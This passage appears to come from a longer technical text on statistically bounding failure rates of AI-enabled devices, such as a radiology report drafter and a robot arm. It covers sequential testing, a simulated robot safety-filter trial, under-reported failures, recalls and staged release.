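A long record of good results can also hide a recent decline. If the drafter handles 5,000 pneumothoraces without an omission and an update then raises its omission rate to 5%, the next 500 cases will contain about 25 omissions, but the overall rate will still be under 0.5%. The manufacturer therefore has to start new tests regularly, and each one uses up part of the permitted chance of error.

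Trakas and colleagues handle this by giving each later test a smaller share of the chosen limit, so that the total never exceeds it. A manufacturer could use their formula for successive versions of the drafter. With a total limit of 5%, a 1% bound would require about 370 failure-free cases for the first version and about 785 for the tenth.

To raise an alarm, a monitor needs a lower bound on the failure rate to show that the rate has gone above the limit. Banerjee and Raju cite a method that calculates such bounds from many machine-generated labels and a few true ones, which would save radiologists a lot of checking. The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the rate is acceptable, because there may be too few cases to tell.

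### A trial on simulated robots

The safety filter from Trakas and colleagues shrinks its margin for prediction errors as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, they tried it on a wheeled robot in a simulated maze. In every setting, the chance that the error exceeds the margin had to stay below 30% per step, but the tests used a stricter limit of 20% or 25% to leave room for the risk to rise afterwards.

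The researchers ran 200 simulations for each setting. The table gives the results for the version of their method that allowed the smallest margins.

| Test limit per step | Allowed chance of a false certificate | Steps between new tests | Average margin, as a share of the largest | Average mission time | Steps that broke the filter's safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 50 | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
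| 25% | 15% | 50 | 53% | 51.3 s | 7.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 50 | 61% | 51.8 s | 5.4% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 100 | 60% | 51.7 s | 5.8% |
| 25% | 10% | 10 | 55% | 51.4 s | 6.8% |

The condition limits how quickly the robot may use up its remaining safety distance. A robot that always kept the largest margin took 54.4 seconds and never broke the condition. With no margin, it took 48.7 seconds and broke the condition in 24.9% of steps.

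None of the new method's 200 runs at any setting exceeded the 30% risk limit, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on how often a run would exceed it. Two existing methods that control only the average error over time exceeded the limit at least once in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs. One of them was as fast as the new method, so the new method's main advantage was staying within the limit at every step.

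That limit is far too loose to protect a person. The paper also derives a bound on the chance that the robot leaves the safe region at all. In the first setting, this bound reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest point when the robot could use a smaller margin. The guarantee also depends on knowing how quickly the risk can rise. With the crudest estimate of that rate, the robot kept almost the full margin in four of the five settings and gained little or no time.

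In a separate example with simulated share prices, the method certified a margin on day 725, but the risk of exceeding that margin later rose above the limit again.

### Failures that nobody reports

Most manufacturers learn about failures after release from users' reports. If 30,000 uses produce no reported failure, the rule of three gives a bound of $10^{-4}$ per use. But this bounds the rate of *reported* failures. If users report a share $r$ of failures, the bound on all failures is

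$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n\,r}$$

With one failure in ten reported, the bound is $10^{-3}$.

The US General Accounting Office found in 1986 that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, though reporting duties have become stricter since then. For medicines, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. If device problems were also reported only 6% of the time, 30,000 uses without a report would support a bound of only about 1 in 600. At a reporting rate of 1%, the bound would be 1 in 100.

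The manufacturer therefore needs its own estimate of $r$. It can have radiologists check a random sample of cases and count how many of the failures they find had already led to a report. If users had reported three of 30 such failures, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% lower bound is 2.8%. With $r$ set to 2.8%, the bound for 30,000 uses is 0.36%, with at least 90% confidence overall. If users had reported none of the 30, $r$ could be zero, and the lack of reports would not support any bound.

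The drafter's worst failures are omissions that the radiologist overlooks, and these are also the least likely to be reported because the radiologist doesn't know they happened. A worker whose hand is crushed by the robot arm will almost certainly report it, though near misses may go unrecorded.

The bound also depends on what counts as a use. Among 30,000 X-rays, about 300 show a pneumothorax, so even if every omission were reported, receiving no reports would support a bound of only 1% on the omission rate. If the true rate were 4%, the drafter would omit about 12 pneumothoraces. If each omission had a 10% chance of being reported, there would be a 30% chance of receiving no reports.

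Recalls are another signal. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices that FDA had authorized and found that 60 of them (6%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which is a good reason to monitor most closely at the start. However, a recall rate doesn't measure the failure rate, because one recall can follow a single fault or thousands, and a device with no recall may have failures that nobody traced to it.

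### Releasing in stages

A manufacturer can release a product to a few users first and expand as failure-free use accumulates. This is well justified when testing before release can't establish the required bound. The product is then used with real patients, equipment and requests, and a small first stage limits how many people a hidden fault can harm.

The size of each stage can follow from the current bound. Suppose the improved drafter has passed 60 pneumothoraces, so its omission rate is at most 4.9%. As before, radiologists overlook at most 15% of omissions, and 8% of those lead to serious injury. If the manufacturer allows at most 0.05 expected serious injuries per stage, the first stage can include

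$$\frac{0.05}{0.049 \times 0.15 \times 0.08} \approx 85$$

pneumothoraces, about two months' cases at the hospital in the example. If the drafter omits none, the next stage can include 203 and the one after that 486. By the end, the bound on the omission rate is below 0.4%. Because this plan stops at the first omission, the repeated checks don't weaken its 95% confidence. A plan that tolerates a few omissions needs an anytime-valid method.

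The main objection is that early users bear the uncertainty. The first 85 patients face a possible omission rate of 4.9%, while later patients benefit from what the manufacturer learned from them. Limiting total expected injuries doesn't make this fair to those first patients.

A limit on each person's risk would address much of the objection. In this example, radiologists using the drafter would overlook at most 0.7% of pneumothoraces in the first stage, assuming they never miss one that the draft mentions. Without the drafter they miss 1%, so even the first patients should be no worse off. If nobody has measured how often radiologists overlook the draft's omissions, the bound is 4.9% and the objection still applies. The hospital could then have radiologists record their own findings before opening the draft, at least during the first stage.

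The arm needs a stricter limit, because the worker gets little of the benefit. The manufacturer could cap the arm's speed at 0.13 metres a second, the limit given earlier for a trapped hand. It could then observe many of the arm's mistakes without the arm crushing anyone. These results would apply at full speed only if the model made the same decisions at that speed.

Exposure must also stay small until there has been enough time for failures to be reported. If users report one failure in ten, about ten failures will occur on average before the first report. In the drafter's first stage, a second radiologist could check every X-ray within a day. Finding 85 pneumothoraces means checking about 8,500 X-rays, which would take roughly 700 hours at five minutes each. These checks are expensive, but without them the manufacturer could mistake a lack of reports for safe performance and expand too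 soon.

A university hospital with plenty of specialists is a safer early site than a rural clinic, but its results may not apply to the clinic. The exposure limit should therefore restart at each new type of site, even if the drafter has already handled hundreds of pneumothorax cases elsewhere.
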